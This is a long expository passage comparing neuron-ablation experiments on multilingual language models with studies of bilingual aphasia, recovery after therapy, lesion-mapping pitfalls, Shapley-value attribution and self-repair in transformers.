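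The remaining neurons may still include some that favour particular languages. The researchers excluded only neurons among the 1% with the lowest LAPE scores. When Gurgurov and colleagues relaxed that threshold to 2% for the same model, their count of German neurons rose from 284 to 651, so many neurons just beyond the cut-off also favour German.

Namazifard and Galke acknowledge that they measured the effects only by perplexity, and suggest testing the models on tasks. One option would be to ask about Persian New Year in both English and Persian. If the ablated neurons held cultural knowledge, the model should do worse in both languages. If it did worse only in Persian, the neurons probably had more to do with the language.

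### Tests that would separate steering from knowledge

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts after an ablation that makes a model worse at language X. The last column lists the closest tests among the studies discussed so far.

| Test | If the parts steered the model towards X | If they held knowledge of X | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding X while answering with a label or in another language | Normal | Impaired | Mondal and colleagues; Le and Li; the September 2026 experiments |
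| Translating out of X and into X | Good out of X; translations into X come out in another language | Poor in both directions | Nobody after an ablation; Gurgurov and colleagues only added activity |
| Continuing a text begun in X | Good X, or a switch to another language | Errors within X | Several studies, but only through perplexity |
| Judging grammaticality in X | Normal | Closer to guessing | Issam and colleagues, for grammar units |
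| Repeating a failed task with examples in X in the prompt | Large improvement | Little improvement | Nobody |

The second column applies to a general loss of knowledge. If the ablated parts held only what the model needs to write X, the model would still understand X and translate from it, but would make errors when writing it.

Most of the studies cover only one or two rows. Namazifard and Galke used only perplexity, as Armstrong and colleagues did for natural languages. Cui and colleagues used perplexity and the fit to brain activity, which doesn't test comprehension. Le and Li used a single multiple-choice test for each language, along with graded answers. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade written answers, and a grade can fall because the answer is in the wrong language or because it is bad. The September 2026 experiments combined perplexity with a comprehension test but didn't test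 translation or grammaticality.

Examples in the prompt resemble the cues clinicians give patients. A few examples can't teach a model Hindi, so a large improvement would show that much of the language had survived. The examples shouldn't contain words needed in the answer, since the model could copy them.

Experimenters can also block a model from using any word of the other languages, which no clinician can do with a patient. *Language Confusion Gate* proposes this as a fix for language confusion, but it would also work as a test after an ablation. If a model that had been answering in English wrote accurate Hindi once the other languages were blocked, the ablation could not have removed its knowledge of how to write Hindi. If it wrote broken Hindi, the knowledge might be gone, or the ablation might have disturbed the model in some other way.

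A model need not rely on one small component to steer which language it uses. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* found no small set of neurons that selectively disrupted a language's structural properties, and proposes that control over language is spread across neurons that respond consistently despite changes in script or word order. If so, an ablation could weaken the model's control over a language without removing any part dedicated to selecting it.

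Even with all these tests, comparing damage to comprehension with damage to production is difficult because the scores have different scales. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tried to do this by ablating one attention head or sublayer at a time, but withdrew its index of which sites mattered more for reading or for writing because the index depended on the arbitrary scales of the two scores. A complete failure to write Hindi alongside normal comprehension would be clear on any scale, but the difference between a 20% loss in one and a 10% loss in the other might not mean anything.

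## What recovery and relearning show about what was lost

A.D., the nun whose languages alternated, regained each one too quickly to have relearned it. But recovery usually takes weeks or months, and patients hear and practise words in the meantime. Suppose a stroke patient can't say *manzana* (Spanish for "apple") in March but can in June. If a therapist has drilled her on it every week, she may have relearned a word that the stroke destroyed. How a language comes back is therefore evidence about the third premise of the localization claim, that failure means loss.

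### Return, compensation and new learning

After a stroke, a patient may recover a word in at least three ways. Tissue that the stroke disturbed but didn't kill may start working again, which is called spontaneous return. Healthy tissue elsewhere may take over the work, which is called compensation. Or the patient may learn the word again. Spontaneous return shows that the knowledge survived. Compensation is harder to interpret, because the tissue that takes over may have held the knowledge all along or may have acquired it after the stroke. A patient who improves with teaching may not have lost the word either, because practice can also restore access to a word she still knows.

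Goral, Norvik and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-language generalization of language treatment in multilingual people with post-stroke aphasia*, note that people with aphasia improve with time as well as with therapy, especially in the first weeks and months. To separate the two effects, researchers can test patients several times before therapy begins. Grasemann, Peñaloza and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models*, did this with 13 Spanish-English bilinguals. Before therapy in Spanish began, one of them named 3, then 5, then 6 of 15 words in English. The patient may have recovered these words spontaneously, but still used English more than half the time and so could have relearned them in everyday conversation.

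Language models are simpler in this respect, because their weights don't change unless someone trains them. If an ablated model regains a language without further training, it must be using knowledge it still has.

### Therapy in one language, gains in two

Many multilingual patients receive therapy in only one language, often the majority language of the country where they live. To find out whether this helps their other languages, Goral and colleagues pooled 40 studies with a total of 85 people. They expressed each improvement as Hedges' *g*, an estimate of the change measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

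| Improvement after therapy (*g*) | Treated language | Untreated language |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| All tests, corrected for bias | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Practised words, or their translations | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Other words in the same tasks | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| All tests at a later follow-up | 0.70 | 0.13 (not reliably above zero) |

The correction accounts for less precise studies reporting larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The follow-up figures come from only 12 people for the treated language and 11 for the untreated one.

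Unpractised words improved about equally in both languages. Therapy, spontaneous recovery or taking the same test twice could explain this gain, because the meta-analysis compared patients only with their own earlier scores. Practised words improved by a further 0.78 in the treated language, and their translations by a further 0.22 in the untreated one. Spontaneous recovery shouldn't improve those translations more than other words, so the 0.22 is the best evidence that therapy itself carries over to the untreated language. Some of it may still be a selection effect, because therapists often choose words that a patient has failed to name, and some of those failures happen by chance and wouldn't recur on a second test.

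The gains also varied with the age at which patients had learned the treated language. Therapy in a first language produced a gain of 0.56 in that language and 0.32 in the others. When patients had learned the treated language between the ages of about 7 and 18, the gains were only 0.35 and 0.18. Yet the largest gains, 0.70 and 0.43, came from treating languages learned in adulthood. This group had only 11 patients, all of whom had used the later language extensively before the stroke. Goral and colleagues suggest that this heavy use explains the result, but the original studies recorded language use too inconsistently for them to check. Proficiency and the distance between the languages had no detectable effect, though most patients had known all their languages fairly well.

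### What transfer implies about shared knowledge

Therapy in English can't teach a patient the sounds of *manzana*, the Spanish word for "apple". If she practises "apple" and then finds *manzana* easier to say, the Spanish word must have survived the stroke, unless she relearned it outside therapy. Goral and Lerman (2020), in *Variables and Mechanisms Affecting Response to Language Treatment in Multilingual People*, describe models in which activation spreads from a practised word to its translation through a network of meanings. In these models the two languages share meanings, so transfer from one to the other is evidence against two wholly separate systems. The sounds of the words could still be stored in separate places.

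The argument is weaker for cognates, words such as "tiger" and the French *tigre* that resemble each other in form and meaning, because practising one also practises much of the other's sound. Non-cognates would make a fairer test, but the evidence on them is mixed. Ansaldo and Ghazi Saidi (2014), in *Aphasia Therapy in the Age of Globalization*, cite one Spanish-English patient whose gains transferred only for cognates and another whose gains transferred only for non-cognates, after broadly similar therapy.

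Gains in grammar can transfer too. Ansaldo and Ghazi Saidi describe a speaker of Hebrew, English and French who practised pronouns and gender agreement in English and improved in both English and French. A second course of therapy, aimed at speaking faster in English, also sped up the patient's French but not their Hebrew. The researchers who treated this patient attributed the pattern to structural similarities between English and French. Those similarities could explain the gains in grammar, but it is less clear why they would help someone speak faster.

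A lack of transfer is weak evidence that two languages are separate. In another case from the same review, a speaker of Spanish and Italian kept naming pictures in Spanish when asked for Italian. After therapy in Italian, the patient kept naming them in Italian when asked for Spanish. The therapy can't have destroyed the patient's Spanish, so it probably strengthened Italian enough to suppress Spanish. If therapy in one language both refreshes shared knowledge and suppresses the other language, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible transfer.

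### A network fitted to each patient

To predict how individual patients would respond to therapy, Grasemann and colleagues fit a small neural network called BiLex to each patient separately. BiLex has three maps, which are grids of artificial neurons trained so that similar items lie close together. One map represents the meanings of 638 nouns and serves both languages. The other two represent the sounds of those nouns, one in English and one in Spanish. Connections link all three maps and grow stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. To simulate naming a picture, the researchers activate a meaning and let the activation spread to the sound map of the chosen language. The answer is correct if the most active neuron there belongs to the right word.

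The researchers first train the network on a mixture of English and Spanish that follows the patient's own history. For a patient who learned English as an adult, English words are added late. They then delete a round patch of neurons from the meaning map, sized so that the network does about as badly as the patient on a test of meaning, which includes choosing whether a palm tree or a fir tree goes with a pyramid. If the network still names pictures too well, they delete neurons from the sound maps until its score in each language matches the patient's. Finally, they retrain the damaged network on 30 words in the language of therapy, and let activation from those words adjust the connections to the other language.

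Six settings control the retraining. The researchers chose the values that worked best for 12 patients, used them to predict the response of the thirteenth, and repeated this for every patient. After four sessions of therapy, the predictions accounted for 54% to 82% of the variation in how well patients named words in the treated language. They were less accurate for the untreated language, where BiLex generally underestimated transfer.

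One of BiLex's failed predictions was for patient P4, who made no errors on the test of meaning but couldn't name any of 60 pictures in either language. To match these scores, Grasemann and colleagues had to delete almost all the neurons in the map of English sounds, and the network then predicted no response to therapy in English. P4 did respond, though only a little. They expect larger maps to solve this problem, but P4 may still have had the English words and been unable to access them. BiLex can't represent blocked access, because it simulates damage only by deleting neurons. Its successful predictions therefore don't show that the other patients relearned lost words rather than regaining access to words they still had.

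A good fit also doesn't show where a patient's lesion is, because the researchers matched the deletions to test scores, not brain scans. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show how little a fit can reveal about location. They added random noise to the weights of LLaVA, a language model that can also process images. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion of units and noise strength, each with 50 random seeds, and looked for the run that best matched each of 278 patients. For 97.8% of the patients, some run matched on at least six of seven response types, including correct names, invented words and no answer.

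When Yang and colleagues limited the noise to units that had responded distinctively during naming, the share of good matches changed by only about one percentage point. If damage to two different sets of units fits the patients equally well, we can't tell from the fit which set corresponds to their lesions.

### Letting the network choose the language of therapy

Researchers can simulate therapy in English on a damaged network, return the network to its damaged state, then simulate therapy in Spanish and compare the results. *Telerehabilitation for Word Retrieval Deficits in Bilinguals With Aphasia* describes a randomized trial that tested this approach in 48 Spanish-English bilinguals. BiLex predicted which therapy language would bring each patient the greatest gains across both languages. One group received therapy in that language, and the other group received the same therapy in the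 other language. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the people assessing them should know who is in which group.

Swathi Kiran of Boston University and colleagues published the results in 2026. Galvin reports in *BU Researchers Use "Digital Twins" to Predict Language Recovery After Stroke* that all the patients improved, but with no clear difference between the groups. *The evolution of word retrieval errors during semantic feature-based therapy* reports that the patients' brain injuries had happened at least six months earlier, so spontaneous recovery probably explains little of the improvement.

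In Boston University's *How AI is unlocking new paths to recovery for bilingual aphasia patients*, Kiran says the simulations did capture differences between patients when the team grouped them by language history and severity. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the randomized groups would be, because dividing 48 people into subgroups creates many chances to find a pattern. Miikkulainen and Kiran (2026), in *Gaining Insight into Brain Damage and Rehabilitation through Digital Twins*, call the approach "promising", but the main comparison gives clinicians no reason yet to follow BiLex's choice of language. The simulations could still be accurate, because if most patients benefit about equally from therapy in either language, even a perfect prediction of the better one would make only a small difference, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

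### Retraining damaged language models

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran an early relearning experiment on DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights. They trained it to pick out names of people, places and organizations in text. Then they ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every name and makes no false identifications, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, the score rose to 0.915.

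Other neurons had taken over. The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of these neurons had already responded to related words. For example, one that used to respond to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" soon responded to "Palestinian" and "Damascus" as well. Because this compensation took training, it doesn't show that the model had kept its knowledge of place names.

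The recovery wasn't obviously fast, either. The intact model learned the task in three passes, and the damaged one still scored slightly lower after eight, at 0.928. In a second model, DistilGPT2, removing the neurons ranked highest for place names lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently missed many of the neurons that mattered most. Retraining after the targeted removal raised the score to 0.507, well above its original level, so the model was still learning the task as well as recovering it.

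Recovery and new learning are also hard to separate in *Bridging Brains and Models*, in which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged and retrained a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Each of the 16 layers in their model, OLMoE, has 64 experts and uses eight per token. They reset one expert at a time to random weights to see which ones mattered for grammar. Then they reset the most important 10% of the experts whose damage had lowered the grammar score. They froze the damaged experts so that training couldn't repair them, and trained the others on everyday English dialogues.

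The grammar test used sentence pairs, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 57.4% after the damage and rose to 65.4% after retraining, which restored 44% of the loss. In a separate experiment on experts that mattered for meaning, retraining on the dialogues restored about 25% of the loss. Training on examples from the grammar test raised accuracy to 98.9% on held-out pairs. The intact model never scored that high, so much of this gain must be new learning. Some of the gain from the dialogues may also be new learning, and training the intact model on the same dialogues would show how much.

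### Measuring savings

If part of a language survives an ablation, the model should relearn the language faster than a model that never knew it. The savings are the proportion of training that this makes unnecessary:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{ablated}}}{N_{\text{scratch}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{ablated}}$ is the number of training steps the ablated model needs to reach a chosen perplexity in the language, and $N_{\text{scratch}}$ is the number an untrained model needs. If an ablated model relearns Italian in 500 steps and an untrained model takes 10,000, the savings are $1 - 500/10{,}000$, or 95%.

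The ablated model still has its Spanish and English, so it would learn Italian quickly even if none of its Italian remained. The untrained model has to learn everything from scratch, including basic sentence structure. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 95% of the ablated model's Italian survived.

To control for this, the experimenter can teach the ablated model a comparable language that it has never seen. Suppose the model's training text contained no Romanian, that the ablated model learns Romanian in 800 steps, and that an untrained model would again need 10,000. The savings for Romanian are 92%, although the model had no Romanian to retain. A better measure of what survived of the Italian compares the two languages directly:

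$$1 - \frac{N_{\text{relearned}}}{N_{\text{new}}} = 1 - \frac{500}{800} = 37.5\%$$

If Romanian had also taken 500 steps, this figure would be zero, and the original 95% would be no evidence that any Italian had survived.

A comparable language is hard to find, because Romanian may be harder than Italian and a large commercial model has probably seen some text in most written languages. Researchers can avoid both problems by training their own small models, as Harrasse and colleagues did to study shared features. They could train a second model on the same text without the Italian, ablate a similar set of neurons, and then teach Italian to both models, since only the first could have retained any.

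Ablation may not damage grammar and vocabulary equally. To test them separately, an experimenter could replace the stem of every Italian word with an invented one, keeping the endings and word order. If the ablated model learned this disguised Italian as quickly as real Italian, it probably retained little Italian vocabulary. If it learned disguised Italian faster than Romanian disguised in the same way, it may have retained some Italian grammar.

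An experimenter could also test the model on words it hasn't practised, as is done in therapy. They could retrain it on Italian texts about food, then test it on Italian weather words that never appeared in those texts. If the model could use those words again, it must have kept them, provided that it couldn't guess them from similar Spanish words.

The savings also depend on what the experimenter sets to zero. A neuron with input $x$ and incoming weights $w$ has activation $a = f(w \cdot x)$ and output pattern $v$. Training adjusts $v$ in proportion to $a$, and $w$ in proportion to how strongly $v$ affects the error. If the experimenter zeroes only $v$, the neuron still detects what it did before, and training can quickly rebuild its output. If the experimenter zeroes both $v$ and $w$, and $f(0) = 0$, training adjusts neither, so the neuron stays inactive however long training lasts.

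To test whether a set of neurons stored Italian, experimenters should therefore keep those neurons disabled throughout retraining, as Wang and colleagues did with their damaged experts. If the model still relearned Italian much faster than the control language, some of its Italian must have been stored elsewhere. If it relearned Italian no faster, the disabled neurons may have stored the Italian it lost.

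## When the damaged part is not the responsible part

Even if a system has really lost a language, the fourth premise of the localization claim, attribution, can fail, because the damage usually covers more than the responsible part. Neurologists try to find that part by comparing many patients, but in 2014 a group in London showed that the standard method for doing this produces systematic errors.

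### How arteries mislead

In the standard method, researchers divide each patient's scan into voxels and check, one voxel at a time, whether patients with damage there are more likely to have the deficit. This univariate method works well if damage to one voxel is unrelated to damage to the others. In strokes, however, the same groups of voxels are damaged together in many patients because the same artery supplies them.

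Suppose naming pictures depends on area A, and losing either half of A disrupts naming. Area B plays no role in naming, but strokes that damage A always damage B too. Of 100 patients, 20 have lost the front half of A and B, 20 have lost the back half of A and B, five have lost only B, and 55 have damage elsewhere. The 40 patients with damage to A can't name pictures.

| Area | Damaged among the 40 with the deficit | Damaged among the 60 without it | Correlation with the deficit |
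|---|---|---|---|
| Front half of A | 20 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Back half of A | 20 | 0 | 0.61 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 0.90 |

A univariate analysis would identify B as the most important area. The only evidence against B is the five patients who lost it and can still name pictures. Without them, no method could tell A from B. Moore and colleagues point out in their guide to lesion mapping that regions can't be separated if strokes always damage them together.

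Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is in practice. They took the scans of 581 stroke patients and invented the deficits, because nobody knows for certain which tissue a real deficit depends on. They chose one voxel, labelled patients as impaired if their lesions included it, and ran the standard analysis to see where it would place the critical tissue. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels. On average, the centre of the area the analysis identified was 15.7 mm from the true voxel.

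The errors followed the layout of the arteries. Sites in the cortex tended to shift inward to the white matter, and sites in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches. With errors this large, a univariate map of strokes would have little chance of separating single-language sites from shared ones only a few millimetres away.

In these simulations, the identified area always contained the true voxel, even though the area's centre was elsewhere. The method did worse when a deficit depended on more tissue. One set of simulations used Brodmann areas, which are numbered regions of the cortex. Mah and colleagues invented a deficit that usually followed damage to at least a fifth of either area 39, in the parietal lobe, or area 44, in the frontal lobe. The analysis placed most of the critical tissue outside both areas, with its centre in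 the superior temporal gyrus.

The simulation used areas 39 and 44 because researchers disagree about the cause of visuospatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. Some evidence links neglect to those two areas, while another lesion study linked it to the superior temporal gyrus. The simulation doesn't resolve the disagreement, but it shows that a lesion study could implicate the superior temporal gyrus even if neglect came from damage to areas 39 and 44. The analysis also placed the centre of the inferred region outside both of the areas responsible when the simulated deficit depended on two regions that researchers have linked to picture naming.

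### Why more patients do not help

Random errors tend to cancel out as a study grows, but this error doesn't. If the imaginary study had 1,000 patients in the same proportions, B would still have a correlation of 0.90. Repeating the study in another hospital wouldn't help either, because people's arteries are laid out in much the same way everywhere.

In one respect, more patients make the problem worse. For two yes-or-no variables with correlation $r$ in a study of $N$ patients, the usual test statistic is

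$$\chi^2 = N r^2$$

With 90,469 voxels and the significance threshold Mah and colleagues used, this statistic must exceed about 28. An irrelevant voxel whose damage correlates with the deficit at only 0.2 will cross that threshold once the study has about 700 patients.

*Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses* (Moore, Rorden and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in 384,780 simulated analyses based on scans of 959 stroke patients. With larger samples, the analyses identified more of the true target, but a larger share of the voxels they identified lay outside it. In the univariate analyses with significant results, an average of 96% of the significant voxels were outside the target.

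A third of the significant univariate results did not overlap the target at all. Nearly all of these misses came from analyses that left out rarely damaged voxels, a common precaution. When the researchers included only voxels damaged in more than a tenth of patients, 41% of the analyses still found a significant result, but only 22% of those results overlapped the target. An analysis that leaves out the critical tissue can therefore still produce a significant result in other tissue that tends to be damaged along with it.

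In *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018) use an imaginary disease to separate this problem from the complexity of the brain. The disease destroys one randomly chosen voxel at a time. Even if a function depended on several areas, a univariate analysis would eventually locate them all correctly, though it would need many patients. With real strokes, it can converge on the wrong place even if the function depends on a single voxel.

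### Dividing the credit between two parts

Even an experimenter who could remove any component of a system would still have to decide how much credit each one deserves. Let $v(S)$ be the system's performance when only the components in the set $S$ are working, and let $N$ be the set of all components. Ablating component $i$ alone measures $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, which can understate $i$'s contribution if another component does the same job.

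The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different measure in 1953, for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine starting with nothing and adding the components one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of a component is the average change in performance when it joins, taken over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ components, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

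With only two components, A joins first half the time and second half the time, so the formula becomes

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

The table shows both measures for three simple systems, in which performance is either 1 or 0. The results for B are the same as for A.

| When the function works | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Credit to A from single ablation | Shapley value of A |
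|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both parts are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both parts or neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When either of two parts is enough for a function, ablating them one at a time gives neither any credit, although the function fails if both are removed. The Shapley value corrects this by giving each part 1/2. But it also gives each part 1/2 when both are needed, so a developer can't use it to predict whether removing one part will disable the function or do nothing.

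The third system can arise in practice when two parts inhibit each other. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that a second lesion, in the opposite frontal lobe, can reverse neglect caused by damage to the parietal lobe. The woman whose mother tongue improved when her damage spread to the cortex may be a bilingual example. In such a system, each part has a Shapley value of zero, the same as a part that does nothing.

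A further quantity separates the three cases:

$$v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between two parts is −1 when either part is enough, 1 when both are needed, and 2 when the function works with both parts intact or both damaged, but not with only one damaged. Calculating it for two parts takes only four measurements. With 41 brain areas there are about 2.2 trillion combinations, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of them.

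### Testing four methods on invented deficits

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) tested whether better statistics could overcome the problem. They divided the same 581 scans that Mah and colleagues had used into 41 Brodmann areas, made one or two areas responsible for an invented function, and then tried to find those areas with four methods.

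Two of the methods were univariate. Lesion symptom correlation (LSC) correlates performance with the amount of damage in each area, and lesion symptom mapping (LSM) compares the performance of patients with and without damage there. The other two were multivariate, which means they consider all areas together. Multi-area pattern prediction (MAPP) trains a program to predict performance and measures how much the predictions worsen without information about one area. Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) estimates each area's Shapley value. Strokes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of damage, so MSA also uses a trained program to predict performance for the rest.

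The table shows the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as responsible or not, when performance was simply normal or impaired.

| Invented function | LSC | LSM | MAPP | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on one area | 33% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Needs both of two areas | 22% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Needs either of two areas | 39% | 47% | 98% | 93% |
| Works with both or neither | 41% | 47% | 95% | 95% |

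The univariate methods found the single responsible area every time, but they also implicated at least half of the other areas. Correcting for the total size of each patient's lesion raised the accuracy of LSM in that test from 48% to 71%. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, objects that this correction makes cortical areas look less important than they are, because lesions that reach the cortex are generally larger than those beneath it.

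MSA's success in the last row is surprising, because the exact Shapley values there are zero. MSA may have found the two responsible areas only because its estimates for them were slightly off from zero, since the researchers counted contributions of any size in simulations without noise.

The multivariate methods did less well when performance declined gradually with damage. With two responsible areas, their accuracy ranged from 52% to 94%. They still assigned at most 21% of the credit to the wrong areas, compared with 87% or more for the univariate methods. Noise also worsened MSA's results. When either of two areas was enough and the simulation included 50% noise, MSA assigned 53% of the credit to the wrong areas.

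The test was also easier than real lesion mapping, because the invented functions depended on exactly the 41 areas that the methods used. A real function may depend on part of one area and part of its neighbour. Nachev, who worked on both this study and Mah's, warned in 2014 that dividing the brain into large regions hides the error inside them.

Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, showed that mapping results depend heavily on which deficit is studied. They used lasso regression, a multivariate method designed to explain a deficit with as few areas as possible, on data from 180 stroke patients. They repeated each analysis 100 times, each time with 120 randomly drawn patients. The method identified the correct area almost perfectly when they simulated a deficit that depended on one area, but when they analyzed patients' actual problems with attention and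 visual construction, the selected areas were very different from one sample to the next.

They give several possible explanations, including too few patients and deficits that depend on many areas. Their main objection is that predicting a deficit isn't the same as finding its cause. If several areas are nearly always damaged together, a program can predict the deficit equally well from any of them. Stroke damage is so repetitive that a few dozen patterns account for almost all the variation across more than 900,000 voxels.

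Mah and colleagues found that a multivariate method could separate the two areas in their neglect simulation, so the approach can help when the data include enough patients like the five who lost only B. It can't make up for having no such patients. In the 2026 simulations, a multivariate method matched the target better overall, but univariate methods were more likely to find at least part of it. The choice of method may therefore reasonably depend on whether researchers are more concerned about missing a site or reporting a false one.

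### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Lesions in very different places can cause the same symptom. Since 2015, researchers have tried to explain this by using lesion network mapping to look for a brain network that all the lesions affect. More than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials rely on the technique, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

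The researchers don't measure the patients' own networks. They use scans of about 1,000 healthy people to build a matrix $C$, in which $C_{i,r}$ shows how closely activity in region $i$ follows activity in region $r$. If a patient's lesion is in region $i$, they take row $i$ of the matrix. For $K$ patients whose lesions are in regions $i_1, \dots, i_K$, the map's value at region $r$ is essentially

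$$\text{map}_r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{i_k,\,r}$$

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, point out what happens when the lesions are scattered across the brain. The average of the chosen rows approaches the average of all the rows, which is the same for every disorder. The map then mostly shows which regions are well connected in healthy people.

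They re-analyzed 102 published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled the sum of the matrix's rows. One map for aphasia, based on 20 patients, had a correlation of 0.74 with that sum. They also took a set of lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of controlling their own actions and replaced them with randomly placed ones. Over 1,000 repetitions, the resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original map.

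The method's defenders reply that they already knew about this overlap and test for it. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard reanalyzed their data and concluded that the maps are specific to each disorder. They say that van den Heuvel's team left out the usual comparison with lesions that cause other symptoms. Van den Heuvel doubts that any further test can help, because every map comes from the same matrix. His team compared 78 maps with maps from random lesions, and 70 did not differ significantly, even by a lenient standard.

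Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tried a stricter version of the method. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' size, shape and overlap, and kept only the parts of the map that random lesions rarely produced. For visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, the remaining parts were in plausible places. Nothing remained for migraine, for which they had 11 lesions, or for a mixture of lesions from different disorders.

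These results suggest that the critics overstate their case if they mean that no map can contain specific information. But visual deficits are a fairly easy case to map, because lesions that impair vision probably cluster in visual areas, whose rows of the matrix will naturally point to other visual areas. A more convincing test would be whether the maps predict new patients' symptoms better than lesion locations do.

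### Choosing what to ablate

An experimenter can remove any single component of a neural network and leave its neighbours alone, as Xu's imaginary disease does in a brain. Artificial neurons have no shared blood supply that would make them fail together. But experimenters usually choose neurons that score high on some measure of activity or importance, and this can bring the same problem back.

Suppose two neurons are active only on Italian text. One raises the probability of Italian words, while the other adds almost nothing to the output. LAPE, which scores neurons by their activity, would rate them equally. If an experimenter ablates both and the model's Italian gets worse, the second will be counted as an "Italian neuron" despite contributing almost nothing. In a set of thousands, most neurons could be like the second one. Comparing the set with random sets would not reveal this, because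 the comparison shows only that the set as a whole matters.

To narrow the set down, the experimenter can restore the neurons and then disable only half of them. If only one neuron in a set of 1,024 matters, ten rounds of halving will find it. But if two neurons in different halves can each perform the function alone, disabling either half will change nothing, as in the first row of the Shapley table. The experimenter would then have to disable many random combinations and estimate each neuron's contribution from the results. This takes longer, but the experimenter can measure every result, whereas researchers using MSA on stroke patients have to predict most of them.

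### When later layers compensate

Some backups are hard to find because they do little until another component fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several attention heads copied "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed less took over much of the copying.

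In "The Hydra Effect," McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that disabling one attention layer while a model recalled a fact could cause a later layer to contribute more. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The model needed no further training to do this, unlike the damaged networks that regained a skill. It had also been trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

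Ablating a component can therefore have a much smaller effect than the component's normal contribution. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the correct word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.6. Later components must have made up the other 1.4 points. An experimenter can check this by recording the later components' outputs in the intact model and holding them at those values during the ablation. If the score now falls by the full 2 points, compensation by the later components explains the smaller drop.

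*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation in several families of models on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from rescaling rather than from a backup. A model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before calculating the final scores, so removing one contribution can enlarge the rest.

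For example, suppose the head contributes 2 points and everything else contributes 5, for a total of 7. If removing the head makes the residual stream 10% smaller, rescaling divides the remaining 5 points by 0.9, which gives about 5.6. The score falls by about 1.4 points rather than 2, although no other component has changed what it does.

A weak result from a single ablation is thus poor evidence that a component is unimportant, and apparent compensation doesn't prove that the model has a spare copy. Either redundancy or compensation could explain Roll and colleagues' more recent finding that a model showed symptoms only when several layers were disabled together. Ablating the same layers singly and in pairs, first with later outputs free to change and then with them held fixed, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

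### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) relied on the idea that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. To find that place, they used a method called causal tracing. They took a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored the original internal state at one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had a strong effect, so they edited weights there to make the model give a different answer.

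The edits worked, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing had helped. The researchers traced many facts and edited each one at various layers. Some layers were better to edit than others, but knowing where restoring the state had recovered the most probability for a particular fact gave almost no help in predicting where an edit to that fact would work best. They also tried other kinds of editing, including erasing facts and amplifying them. Tracing helped slightly with one kind, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor of success.

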